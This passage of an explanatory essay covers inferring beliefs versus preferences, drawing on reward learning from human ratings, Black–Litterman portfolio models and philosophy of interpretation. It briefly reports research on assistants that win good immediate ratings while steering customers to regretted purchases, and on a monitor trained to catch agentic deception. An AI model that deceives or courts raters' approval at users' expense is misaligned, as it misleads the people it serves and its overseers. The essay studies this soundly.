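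They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But the constant of proportionality can be large. If the first rater is 90% sure that the room is clean and we assume 85%, we will infer that she values hidden dirt at 0.33 instead of 0. If the second is 50% sure and we assume 45%, we will infer 0.82 instead of 0.8. The first error is larger because the first rater thinks hidden dirt is unlikely, so her value for it has little effect on her rating.

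The system may also see only part of what happened. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that how accurately such a system learns rewards depends on how accurate its beliefs are.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré assume that a rater thinks in terms of a few features and adds up what each is worth to her, since nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. They model her beliefs by how strongly she thinks each feature is present in what she sees.

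In their example, a rater judges code by whether it works, whether it is simple, and whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. Suppose working code is worth 2 to her and a vulnerability is worth −5. She looks at a working program with a vulnerability, misses the flaw and rates it 2. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her ratings will fit any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one.

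She then rates a second working program −3 because this time she spots a vulnerability. If we know what she noticed in each program, we can infer from the difference between the ratings that a vulnerability she notices lowers her rating by 5, and we can correct the first program's rating to −3. A system that sees both vulnerabilities but assumes she saw them too would have to reconcile very different ratings of similar programs. Its best estimate would be that a vulnerability lowers her rating by 2.5, the average of 0 and 5.

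The rater doesn't have to judge every case correctly. Lang and Forré prove that her ratings determine the right values if the true features of every possible record are a weighted combination of the features she believes are present in the cases she rates. This requires her to notice each kind of flaw that matters in at least some cases. The proof assumes that we know her beliefs and that the value of a record is a weighted sum of its features.

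We rarely know exactly which features a rater uses. Lang and Forré show that we can use a different model if it *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the covering model, they determine the right values. But a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity, so we can't solve the problem just by making the model more flexible.

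Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from a large AI model, whose internal representation of a full record would supply the features. To imitate what the rater believes, we could show the AI model only what she saw, prompt it to think like her, or use an earlier, less capable version. We would then learn from her ratings how much she values each feature and apply those values to the full record. Lang and Forré call imitating her beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and report no experiments. They also leave open what happens if the covering model only approximately covers her beliefs. The result about small errors applies to the earlier model of the rater, in which she assigns probabilities to whole records.

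### Beliefs about what will happen next

A rater who sees everything in a short clip may still be wrong about what would follow it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show that this kind of mistake is easier to separate from what she wants. They score a clip by adding the rewards within it to the value she expects after it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

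The system estimates $r$ and $V$ together. If two clips end in the same situation, $V$ cancels, so the rater's choice between them depends only on the rewards.

In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly thought the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The raters made different choices, but the system recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of the rewards.

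This method doesn't help with the tidy room, because the rater is unsure about the thing she is rating. We can't cancel her belief by comparing two rooms that look the same, since she will rate both 0.9.

Raters also form beliefs about how capable the agent is. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or crashed, then asked them to compare 15 pairs of clips of faster and more cautious driving (*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, 2025). With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving slightly more often. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the agent does, because a flattering selection would manipulate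 them.

### Show more, model beliefs or ask

The most direct remedy is to let the rater see more. If the raters lift the rug and find dirt, the first will rate the room 0 and the second will rate it 0.8. We then know how much hidden dirt matters to each rater without knowing what she believed before she looked. She doesn't need to inspect every room, as long as she sees some with hidden dirt.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this with a shopping assistant. They trained one model on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customers during training. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants, rate it, find out whether their purchase met their needs and rate it again.

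| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. The simulated outcomes did not have to be perfectly accurate, because the assistant could not change them by making a product sound better. But they have to include what the customer cares about. The researchers expect long chains of consequences to be harder to simulate.

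If people don't have time to check the full record, another AI system can check it for them. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to look for deception in the full record. The monitor reduced deception in a role-playing test by 26.0% more than the best alternative.

The designers could also ask the rater what she thinks happened. Asking how likely the room is to be clean, without paying for the answer, would distinguish the two raters if they answered 90% and 50%. But this works only for things the designers think to ask about. If they ask a programmer whether code she has rated contains a vulnerability, she may look again and find one. Her answer will then no longer reflect what she believed when she rated the code, and they should ask her to rate it again.

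Showing the rater more is the best choice when the agent has the resources to do it, and a few thorough inspections may be enough. Asking her takes little extra effort when there are only one or two obvious things she could have missed. Modelling her beliefs is most useful when she can't check the work even with plenty of time, but that is also when her beliefs are hardest to know.

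## How portfolio construction blends implied and stated beliefs

Investment managers have long had to separate beliefs from wants. A client's portfolio depends on the returns she expects and on how much she dislikes risk, and many combinations of the two lead to the same portfolio. One practical answer is the Black–Litterman model, which combines expected returns inferred from market data with forecasts that the investor states. Goldman Sachs dates it to 1989, when the bank assigned Fischer Black and Robert Litterman to help clients spread their bond holdings across countries. Kolm, Ritter and Simonian (2021), in *Black-Litterman and Beyond*, call it one of the most popular models in quantitative finance.

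### Working backwards from a portfolio

The model builds on Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of how to choose a portfolio. Let $w$ be the list of weights, meaning the share of her wealth that an investor puts in each risky asset. Let $m$ be the returns she expects above what cash would earn. The covariance matrix $S$ records how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together, and $d$ is her risk aversion. She chooses the weights that maximise

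$$w'm - \frac{d}{2}\,w'Sw$$

The first term is her expected return, and the second is a penalty for risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives $m - dSw = 0$, which we can solve in either direction:

$$w = \frac{1}{d}\,S^{-1}m \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = d\,S\,w$$

The first equation gives the best portfolio for someone who expects $m$. The second gives the *implied returns*, the expected returns that would make an observed portfolio the best one. Economists call this calculation *reverse optimisation*. Doubling both $d$ and $m$ leaves the weights unchanged, so we can't infer them separately from the portfolio.

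Suppose an investor holds two assets whose returns are uncorrelated.

| | First asset | Second asset |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of return | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Implied return if $d = 2.5$ | 6% | 1% |
| Implied return if $d = 5$ | 12% | 2% |

She may be fairly relaxed about risk and expect modest returns, or she may be twice as risk-averse and expect returns twice as high. Only one number is missing here, whereas the general rescaling result lets almost any belief fit. The difference comes from assuming that her utility has Markowitz's form and that she and the analyst agree about $S$, which analysts usually estimate from past returns.

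An agent that is missing only $d$ can still change a weight in the wrong direction. Suppose it learns that the second asset will return 1.5% on average. If $d$ is 2.5, this is more than the principal expected, and the agent should raise the weight from 0.4 to 0.6. If $d$ is 5, it is less than she expected, and the agent should cut the weight to 0.3.

Restrictions on the portfolio hide more of the investor's beliefs. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Practice*, a blog post from the software vendor Portfolio Optimizer, covers the main cases. If the weights must add up to 1, with no cash and no borrowing, adding the same amount to every expected return doesn't change the optimal portfolio. With $d$ at 2.5, the portfolio above would then fit expected returns of 8% and 3% as well as 6% and 1%, so we no longer know even their ratio. If the investor also can't bet against an asset, a weight of zero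 gives only an upper limit on the return she expects from it.

### The Black–Litterman procedure

Black and Litterman wanted to stop portfolio software from recommending absurd portfolios. Their 1991 paper, *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, describes an investor who thinks that US bonds will do slightly better than usual and US shares slightly worse. She raises the expected return on the bonds by 0.8 percentage points, lowers that on the shares by 2.5, and leaves the expected returns for other countries unchanged. The software recommends putting 112.9% of her wealth in US bonds and −42.4% in Canadian ones, which means borrowing Canadian bonds to sell them, even though she has no opinion about Canada.

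The software needs an expected return for every asset, so the investor has to enter numbers even for assets she has never thought about. It then gives those numbers the same weight as her real opinions. Black and Litterman replace the placeholder numbers with the returns implied by the whole market, and ask the investor only for the forecasts she has, called her *views*. The procedure has six steps.

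1. Find the market weights $w_{mkt}$, which are each asset's share of the total value of all the assets.
2. Choose a risk aversion for the average investor by assuming how much the market as a whole should earn above cash. Dividing this premium by the variance of the market's return gives $d$. If the two assets above were the whole market, its variance would be 0.6² × 0.04 + 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.016. A premium of 4% would give $d = 2.5$, and a premium of 8% would give $d = 5$.
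3. Compute the implied returns $\Pi = d\,S\,w_{mkt}$ and use them as a first estimate, or *prior*. The true expected returns have a normal distribution around $\Pi$ with covariance $\tau S$, where $\tau$ is a small number. A smaller $\tau$ means more trust in the prior.
4. Write the views as $Pm = Q + \varepsilon$. Each row of $P$ describes a portfolio, and the matching entry of $Q$ is the return the investor expects from it. To say that the first asset will beat the second by 4%, she uses the row $(1, -1)$ and the entry 4%. The error $\varepsilon$ has covariance $\Omega$, which is small for views she holds with confidence.
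5. Combine the two sources, giving more weight to the more certain one:

$$\bar m = \left[(\tau S)^{-1} + P'\Omega^{-1}P\right]^{-1}\left[(\tau S)^{-1}\Pi + P'\Omega^{-1}Q\right]$$

6. Use the blended returns $\bar m$ to compute the best portfolio, $w = (1/d)\,S^{-1}\bar m$.

Chen, Da and Schaumburg (2015), in *Implementing Black-Litterman using an Equivalent Formula and Equity Analyst Target Prices*, show that step 5 gives the same answer as

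$$\bar m = \Pi + \tau S P'\left[P\,\tau S\,P' + \Omega\right]^{-1}(Q - P\Pi)$$

In this version, the last bracket is the gap between the investor's view and what the market already implies, and the terms before it determine how far the estimates move to close that gap. An investor with no views, or whose views match the market's, holds the market portfolio.

A view about some assets also changes the estimates for others that move with them. In one of Black and Litterman's examples, three assets, A, B and C, each have an implied return of 1%. They all respond to the same factor, A most strongly and B least. An investor is certain that A will beat B by 2 percentage points. The most likely reason is that the factor will do well, which would help C too, so the blended returns are 3.9% for A, 1.9% for B and 2.9% for C. If each asset's return depends mostly on news specific to that asset, the same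 view raises C's blended return to only 1.3%.

The investor with the opinion about US bonds now gets a sensible portfolio. She says only that the gap between the returns on US shares and US bonds will be 2 points instead of the 5.5 the market implies. US bonds rise from 16.3% of her portfolio to 67%, US shares fall from 29.7% to 3.3%, and Canadian bonds barely change.

### One view, two portfolios

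Suppose our investor holds the market portfolio of 0.6 and 0.4 and forms the view that the second asset will return 3%. She is as confident in this view as in the prior, so $\Omega$ equals $\tau \times 0.01$ and the asset's blended return is halfway between its prior return and 3%.

| Second asset | $d = 2.5$ | $d = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Return implied by the market | 1% | 2% |
| Her view | 3% | 3% |
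| Blended return | 2% | 2.5% |
| New weight (previously 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The first asset's weight stays at 0.6 in both cases, so she borrows to pay for the increase. Strictly, we should also add the remaining uncertainty about expected returns to $S$ before computing the weights. We ignore this correction because it is small when $\tau$ is small.

The same view adds 0.4 to the weight with the lower $d$ and 0.1 with the higher $d$. With the higher $d$, her forecast is 1 point above the market's instead of 2, and she responds half as strongly to each point. The assumption about the market premium in step 2 therefore has a large effect on the weight, even though it has nothing to do with her view.

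### How the method deals with the ambiguity

Black and Litterman fix the form of utility, which leaves $d$ as the only unknown, and set $d$ using an outside estimate rather than inferring it from anyone's choices. *Risk Factor, Risk Premium and Black-Litterman Model* (Abou Rjaily, Roncalli and Xu, 2024) does the same by assuming a portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its return. We can then compute the implied return of every asset in the portfolio.

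These outside estimates are rough. The market in our example has a standard deviation of about 12.6% a year, so even 50 years of returns would leave a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on the premium. We could hardly tell a premium of 4% from one of 6%. Black and Litterman get premiums for US shares from 5.9% to 9.8%, depending on how much currency risk they assume investors insure against.

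The method also starts from the market's portfolio instead of the client's. Black and Litterman argue that the only sensible neutral forecasts are the returns at which investors with identical views would want to hold exactly the assets that exist. A client's odd reasons for her current holdings can't distort this starting point. However, Portfolio Optimizer cites research by David Ardia and Kris Boudt, who found that the returns implied by some other portfolios, such as an equally weighted one, were slightly better forecasts than those implied by the market.

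Finally, the client states her own beliefs about only the assets on which she has an opinion. This is elicitation, usually without payment for accuracy. She can say that one market will beat another without predicting the return of either, and she can say how sure she is.

The procedure can use two different risk aversions. The $d$ in step 2 is the average investor's. He and Litterman (1999) explain in *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* that a client with a different tolerance for risk can compute her own best portfolio from the same blended returns. Suppose the market's $d$ is 2.5, the client's is 5, and she has no views. She should hold 0.3 of her wealth in the first asset, 0.2 in the second and the rest in cash. If we had used the market's $d$ to infer her beliefs from her holdings, we would have mistaken her caution for pessimism about both assets. We still need to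 find her $d$, for example by asking her about gambles with known odds.

### The investor who works in the sector

A portfolio can also look pessimistic because the client is exposed to an asset's risk outside the portfolio. Suppose the first asset is technology shares, and our investor works for a technology company. If the sector does badly, she may lose her job as well as money on her shares. Assume her job exposes her to the sector as much as investing another 30% of her wealth in it would. She expects a return of 6% and her $d$ is 2.5, so she wants a total exposure of 0.6. Her job already accounts for 0.3, so she holds only 0.3 in shares.

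An agent that worked backwards from her shares alone would infer an expected return of 2.5 × 0.04 × 0.3 = 3%, half of what she really expects. If the agent then received a reliable forecast of 4.5%, it would buy shares to raise her holding from 0.3 to 0.45, which would be right if she had expected 3%. But she expected 6%, so it should sell shares to cut her holding from 0.3 to 0.15, lowering her total exposure from 0.6 to 0.45.

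The Black–Litterman procedure avoids this mistake because it never uses her holdings, but it leads to another. If she has no views, it recommends the market weight of 0.6, which would give her a total exposure of 0.9, 50% more than she wants.

We can correct both mistakes if we know about the job. Black and Litterman let an investor measure risk relative to a benchmark portfolio $b$, the portfolio she would regard as safest. The implied returns become

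$$m = d\,S\,(w - b)$$

Her safest position in the sector is −0.3, which cancels the risk from her job. The formula then gives 2.5 × 0.04 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 6%, which is what she believes.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the view that a portfolio implies. Black and Litterman take one portfolio with 32% in US shares. If the benchmark is the world market, the portfolio implies that US shares will beat cash by 4.15% a year. If the benchmark is a portfolio that suits a US pension fund, with 55% in US shares, the same holdings imply that US shares will do 1.49% worse than cash. They add that a manager who has not done this exercise may not know what views her portfolio represents.

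This suggests that implied returns can be useful even if nobody trusts them. Portfolio Optimizer describes a procedure from William Sharpe and Ulf Herold in which an adviser computes a portfolio's implied returns, shows them to the investor and asks whether she agrees. If she doesn't, they revise the portfolio and repeat the process. Our investor would say that she expects 6% from technology shares, not 3%. The adviser could then ask why she owns so few, and would learn about her job before changing anything.

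### Other ways of combining the two sources

Several later methods keep the blending but relax its assumptions. *Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2012) drops the normal distributions and instead searches for expected returns, and if necessary a covariance matrix, that come as close as possible to making the market portfolio the best one and the investor's views true.

This lets investors have views on risk as well as on returns. Suppose our investor thinks the variance of the first asset will be 0.06 instead of 0.04. With $d$ at 2.5, its market weight of 0.6 now implies a return of 2.5 × 0.06 × 0.6 = 9% instead of 6%. So reverse optimisation depends on beliefs about risk, and an analyst who uses the wrong variance will get the wrong expected return. Bertsimas and colleagues also allow measures of risk other than variance, such as the average loss in the worst cases.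 That helps if the usual form of utility is wrong, but the analyst then has to choose a measure, which the market weights alone do not determine.

Attilio Meucci's *entropy pooling*, from 2008, separates beliefs from utility more cleanly. It starts from a list of scenarios with prior probabilities $p_s$. The investor states views about the distribution of returns, which can concern averages, volatility or the chance of a crash. We then look for new probabilities $q_s$ that satisfy her views and otherwise change the prior as little as possible, by minimising the *relative entropy*

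$$\sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{p_s}$$

Suppose a share will return −10%, 5% or 20%, and the prior gives each result a probability of one third, so the average return is 5%. The investor thinks the average will be 8%, which changes the probabilities to about 24%, 32% and 44%. If she is only half confident, we average the old and new probabilities and get about 29%, 33% and 39%, with an average return of 6.5%.

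This calculation doesn't use risk aversion, which comes in only at the end, when we choose a portfolio. We can estimate the prior from past returns, which makes it independent of anyone's wants, but it may be a poor forecast. The alternative is to derive it from market weights, which again requires us to assume a market premium.

Abou Rjaily and colleagues translate implied returns into a few *factors* that drive many assets at once, such as inflation or interest rates, because a manager who holds hundreds of shares can't have a view on each one. The manager states views about the factors, and the method translates the blended result back into individual assets.

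### Where the views come from

None of these methods determines what an investor should believe. Chen and colleagues used professional analysts' published forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead. From 1999 to 2010, analysts' target prices for large US companies implied an average return of 19.7% over the following year, far more than shares actually earned. One reason is that analysts are more likely to publish a target price for a share they like.

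The analysts were better at predicting which companies in an industry would do well than how well they would do. Chen and colleagues therefore used only relative views, such as that one energy company would beat another, and inferred the general level of returns from the market. The resulting portfolio beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An agent could treat a principal's stated beliefs the same way if it has reason to trust her ranking of the options more than her numbers.

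More recently, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate the views. In *Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*, they asked four small language models from 2024 to predict the returns of 50 large US companies every two weeks. They asked for each prediction repeatedly and used the average answer as the view and the variance as its uncertainty. They then measured how the resulting portfolios would have performed from June 2024 to February 2025.

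| Portfolio | Annualised return |
|---|---|
| Views from Llama 3.1 | 67% |
| Equal amounts of all 50 shares | 36% |
| Views from Qwen 2 | 15% |
| S&P 500 | 12% |
| Views from GPT-4o-mini | −13% |
| Views from Gemma | −26% |

Eight months is a short test, and three of the four models did worse than a portfolio with equal amounts of every stock. The comparison with the S&P 500 also unfairly favors the models, because the researchers chose the 50 companies by their size in March 2025, after the test had ended. Companies grow large partly because their shares have recently risen. The equal-weighted portfolio is a fairer comparison because it had the same advantage.

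Lee and colleagues' measure of confidence is also doubtful, because repeated answers show how consistent a model is, not how accurate. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have zero variance, and the procedure would treat its view as certain. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) proposes a different source of views. Neural networks would estimate whether statements about a company are true, using material such as its earnings and balance sheet. The *entropy* of their answers, which is highest when the answers are evenly split between true and false, would determine the confidence. The proposal is theoretical, so it doesn't yet show that the resulting confidence matches how often the views are right.

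If an agent supplies the views, the blended returns come from the market and the agent, and the client contributes only her attitude to risk, not her beliefs. This is what we want if the agent knows more than she does and measured her attitude to risk without making assumptions about what she believed.

### Do people's portfolios match their stated beliefs?

Reverse optimisation assumes that investors hold the best portfolio for their beliefs. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) tested the link between beliefs and portfolios by surveying clients of the investment company Vanguard and comparing their answers with their accounts. The survey collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

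People who expected higher returns from shares did hold more of them, but the difference was small. Each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year went with only 0.69 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. In the simplest version of the theory, with one risky asset, the share of wealth in it is

$$w = \frac{m}{d \times \text{variance}}$$

so an extra point of expected return should raise $w$ by $1/(d \times \text{variance})$ points. With a standard deviation of 20% a year, the variance is 0.04, and a response of 0.69 requires $d$ to be about 36. Experiments usually find values between 3 and 10. A $d$ of 4 would imply a response of 6.25, about nine times what the survey found.

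Extreme caution can't explain this. Someone with a $d$ of 30 who expected shares to beat cash by 6% would put only 5% of her money in shares, and these investors held far more. Giglio and colleagues also cite a study that measured Vanguard clients' risk aversion with lottery questions and concluded that differences in risk aversion were not enough to explain the weak response.

Inaccurate survey answers explain part of the gap. The researchers asked about expected returns in two ways, directly and through the probabilities of five ranges of returns, and the correlation between the two measures was only 0.49. Using both measures to reduce the effect of errors raised the estimated response to 1.18, which is still far too small.

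They attribute much of the rest to obstacles between beliefs and action. Many people rarely look at their accounts, and some would owe tax if they sold. The response was about three times the average for investors who paid attention, traded often, were confident in their beliefs and held accounts where trades were not taxed. Changes in a person's beliefs barely predicted when she would trade, but if she did, they helped predict whether she would buy or sell and how much.

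An agent that infers beliefs from holdings can greatly underestimate how much investors' expectations differ. When two investors' expected returns differ by 10 percentage points, the optimist has, on average, only about 7 points more of her portfolio in shares. An agent that assumed a $d$ of 4 would conclude that their expectations differed by 4 × 0.04 × 6.9, or about 1.1 points. It would do better to ask them what they expect, and to look at their recent trades instead of a portfolio they may have chosen years ago.

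An adviser who relies on the market's beliefs instead of his client's ignores lasting differences between people, which accounted for between 40% and 60% of the variation in the survey answers. Changes in the average over time accounted for only about 5%. Age, wealth and other characteristics did little to explain who was optimistic, so an adviser can't guess a client's views from her profile.

*Four Facts About ESG Beliefs and Investor Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey about funds that select companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. People may buy these funds for reasons other than profit, and the survey found that those with ethical motives held the most. An agent that ignored those motives and inferred expected returns from holdings alone would overestimate the returns such people expect. In the final data, reported in the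 paper's published version, investors on average expected ESG funds to earn 2.1 percentage points a year less than the market over ten years, and 48% saw no reason to buy them.

Even among people who gave ethics as their main motive, only those who expected ESG funds to beat the market held meaningful amounts of them. So an adviser who knew that a client cared about the environment would still have to ask what she expected an ESG fund to earn before he could tell whether she would want to own one.

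### Beliefs in option prices

Option prices can also be used to infer investors' beliefs. By combining options on a share index, an investor can build a security that pays \$1 only if the index ends within a certain range. Its price depends on how likely investors think that result is and how much they would value an extra dollar if it happened. If the security that pays after a crash costs 18 cents, investors may think a crash has an 18% chance, or they may give it a smaller chance but expect to need money badly afterward.

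Stephen Ross argued in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that we can separate the two if we know enough prices. Let $a_{ij}$ be the price, when the economy is in state $i$, of a dollar that arrives next year only if the economy is then in state $j$. Ross assumed that the value of a dollar, $h$, depends only on the current state. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ and $\beta$ is the discount factor, then

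$$a_{ij} = \beta\,p_{ij}\,\frac{h_j}{h_i}$$

With $K$ states there are $K^2$ prices. The unknowns are $K(K-1)$ probabilities, $K-1$ relative values of a dollar and the discount factor, which also makes $K^2$. To solve for them, let $z_i = 1/h_i$. Since the probabilities of moving from any state add up to 1,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,z_j = \beta\,z_i$$

A theorem about matrices of positive numbers guarantees that only one set of positive $z$ values solves these equations, apart from the choice of unit. We can then calculate the probabilities from the prices. Unlike reverse optimisation, this method needs no outside estimate of risk aversion. In practice, we observe prices only for the economy's current state and have to infer the others from options that expire at different dates.

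Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman replied in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016) that Ross's assumption rules out lasting changes in how much a dollar is worth. Such changes are common in economic models, for example when a recession leaves people permanently poorer. When they occur, Ross's method mistakes part of people's aversion to long-term risk for their beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that every year has a 90% chance of being normal and a 10% chance of being bad, whatever happened the year before. A normal year leaves the value of a dollar unchanged, but a bad year makes people permanently poorer and doubles that value, so a dollar is worth four times as much after two bad years. With a discount factor of 0.9, a dollar paid only if next year is normal costs 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 cents, and a dollar paid only if it is bad costs 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 18 cents. These prices are the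 same every year.

Because the prices don't depend on the current state, the only positive solution to Ross's equations makes all the $z$ values equal. His method therefore implies that a dollar is worth the same in both states, and that a bad year has a probability of 18/(81 + 18), or about 18%, when the true figure is 10%. An agent that used the 18% to decide how much insurance to buy would count the harm of a bad year twice, once in the probability and again in its principal's own need for money.

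## Choosing the assumption that settles the rest

Every way of separating a person's beliefs from her wants relies on an assumption her choices can't confirm, such as that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, that she knows the true frequencies, or that she doesn't care about a proxy. To separate the two, an agent therefore has to choose an assumption and have a reason for choosing it.

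### Constant utility as a convention

The easiest answer is that the choice is only a convention, like measuring temperature in Celsius, because all the belief–utility pairs that fit someone's choices predict the same bets. On this view, we might as well use the pair in which a dollar is worth the same in every state. That pair needs one utility function instead of one for each state, and it always exists if the person's choices satisfy Savage's postulates.

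This is a good defence if we only want to predict her bets. Baccelli agrees, but replies that it is irrelevant if we want to know what she believes. The downhearted surgeon gives his wife's operation an even chance of success, but his bets fit constant utility and a two-thirds chance. Suppose his wife will have the operation only if he thinks the chance is at least 60%. If the decision theorist uses the convention to tell her what he thinks, she will go ahead, although his real opinion would have led her to refuse.

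Baccelli also doubts that simplicity supports the convention. Economists may reasonably keep a doubtful assumption if it is roughly accurate and their theory depends on it. But constant utility is not a rough description of her choices, because the alternatives fit them equally well. Little of economics depends on it either, as insurance economists often do without it.

It isn't even clear which pair of beliefs and utilities is simplest. The paralysed man's wife may think recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis and value money equally either way. Or she may think the two are equally likely and value money nine times as much if he recovers. Both pairs need only one number, nine, but the first has simpler utilities and the second has simpler beliefs. In the dollar and yen case, assuming constant utility gives two different answers, depending on whether utility is constant in dollars or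 in yen.

Constant utility is easier to defend as a factual claim about a particular person and event. We accept it for a coin toss because of what we know about coins and people, and we would give it up if we learned that the person had bet her house on heads.

### Why short explanations are not enough

We could instead look for the simplest explanation of everything a person does, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this doesn't solve the problem when we don't know how rational the person is.

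Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a *reward* $R$, which is what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into behaviour. Her biases, mistakes and false beliefs belong to the planner. Her *policy* $\pi$ is a complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner–reward pair fits her if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the agent already knows $\pi$, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

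Suppose the walker takes her umbrella whenever the sky is dark. All these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | What an agent that pursued this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best act | Comfort ($R$) | Keep her dry |
| Picks the worst act | Discomfort ($-R$) | Get her wet |
| Takes an umbrella under dark skies, whatever she wants | None | Anything |
| Picks the best act | Doing what she already does | Copy her |

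The second pair negates both the planner and the reward. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The third pair works because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. That planner fits her policy with any reward, so her behaviour doesn't rule out anything she might want.

Acting cautiously doesn't protect an agent in this position either. Suppose that under some reward, the best thing it could do is worth $V$ to her, the worst is worth $W$, and what it actually does is worth $v$. It falls short of the best by $V - v$. If she wants exactly the opposite, it falls short by $v - W$. The two shortfalls add up to $V - W$, so at least one is half of that or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

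We might hope to reject the odd pairs because they are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair that fits. A little extra code will apply its planner to its reward, which gives the policy. A little more will turn that policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and add a reward of zero. If the extra code has length $c$, then

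$$K(\text{planner that ignores rewards},\ 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

This holds for every pair that fits, so the pair that ignores rewards is always nearly as simple as the simplest one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little extra code. In the walker's case, "picks the worst act, wants discomfort" is about as short as "picks the best act, wants comfort".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right pair is probably much more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to include the size of each of a person's biases. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy doesn't show which choices are mistakes, and people from different cultures disagree about what is rational.

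This last claim is a conjecture. In the reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one referee objected that the paper did not justify a similar assumption, but found the reply convincing. The conjecture could still be wrong, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might first compute what the person wants and then apply her biases. The pair that ignores rewards would have to contain that program, so it would be slightly longer than the right pair. But an agent would then be relying on a small difference in length that depends on the programming language, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

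Another reply is that we can build equally odd theories in physics, and nobody worries about them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that follows up the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, so using it instead of Einstein's makes no practical difference. But when two accounts of a person predict the same behaviour, it can matter a great deal which one an agent uses to decide what to do for her.

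Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. We can't derive these from behaviour alone. A comment on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. We can easily believe that she would rather not need it. But her behaviour also fits the theory that she really wants heroin, since she would seem to want it once she had tried it, and is making a mistake by not trying it. We reject this theory because of what we already assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree in such judgements, so they must share some of these assumptions.

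Even if we measured the freelancer's beliefs, we would still need assumptions to work out what she wants. If she tells us that she has a 20% chance of winning a contract and then bids for it, she may want the contract, or she may dread it and be bad at avoiding what she dreads. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a 2019 method that starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

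### Interpreting people charitably

Philosophers had proposed assumptions of this kind long before. In "Radical Interpretation", Lewis (1974) asked how we could work out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means by his words from only the physical facts about him. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's actions should make sense given his beliefs and desires. Another is that we should assume Karl has the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place.

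Donald Davidson similarly held that we have to interpret people as largely rational and their beliefs as largely true. This is called the *principle of charity*, although Rawling says it isn't charitable at all, because we can't interpret anyone without it. If we supposed that all of Karl's beliefs were false, we couldn't work out what any of them were about.

Charity rules out the interpretation that the walker wants discomfort and always fails to get it. It is also a reasonable assumption for things people can see for themselves, since someone standing in the rain usually knows it is raining.

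Charity is less useful for working out what the wife believes. Suppose her doctors have told her that 20% of patients like her husband recover within a year. If she believes them, as we would in her place, her insurance choices imply that money is worth 36 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't, which seems extreme. If we assume a more ordinary ratio of two, she must think he has an 82% chance of recovering. We can make her beliefs or her wants look reasonable, but not both. Charity doesn't tell us which to choose, because someone who is largely right and reasonable can still be odd in one respect.

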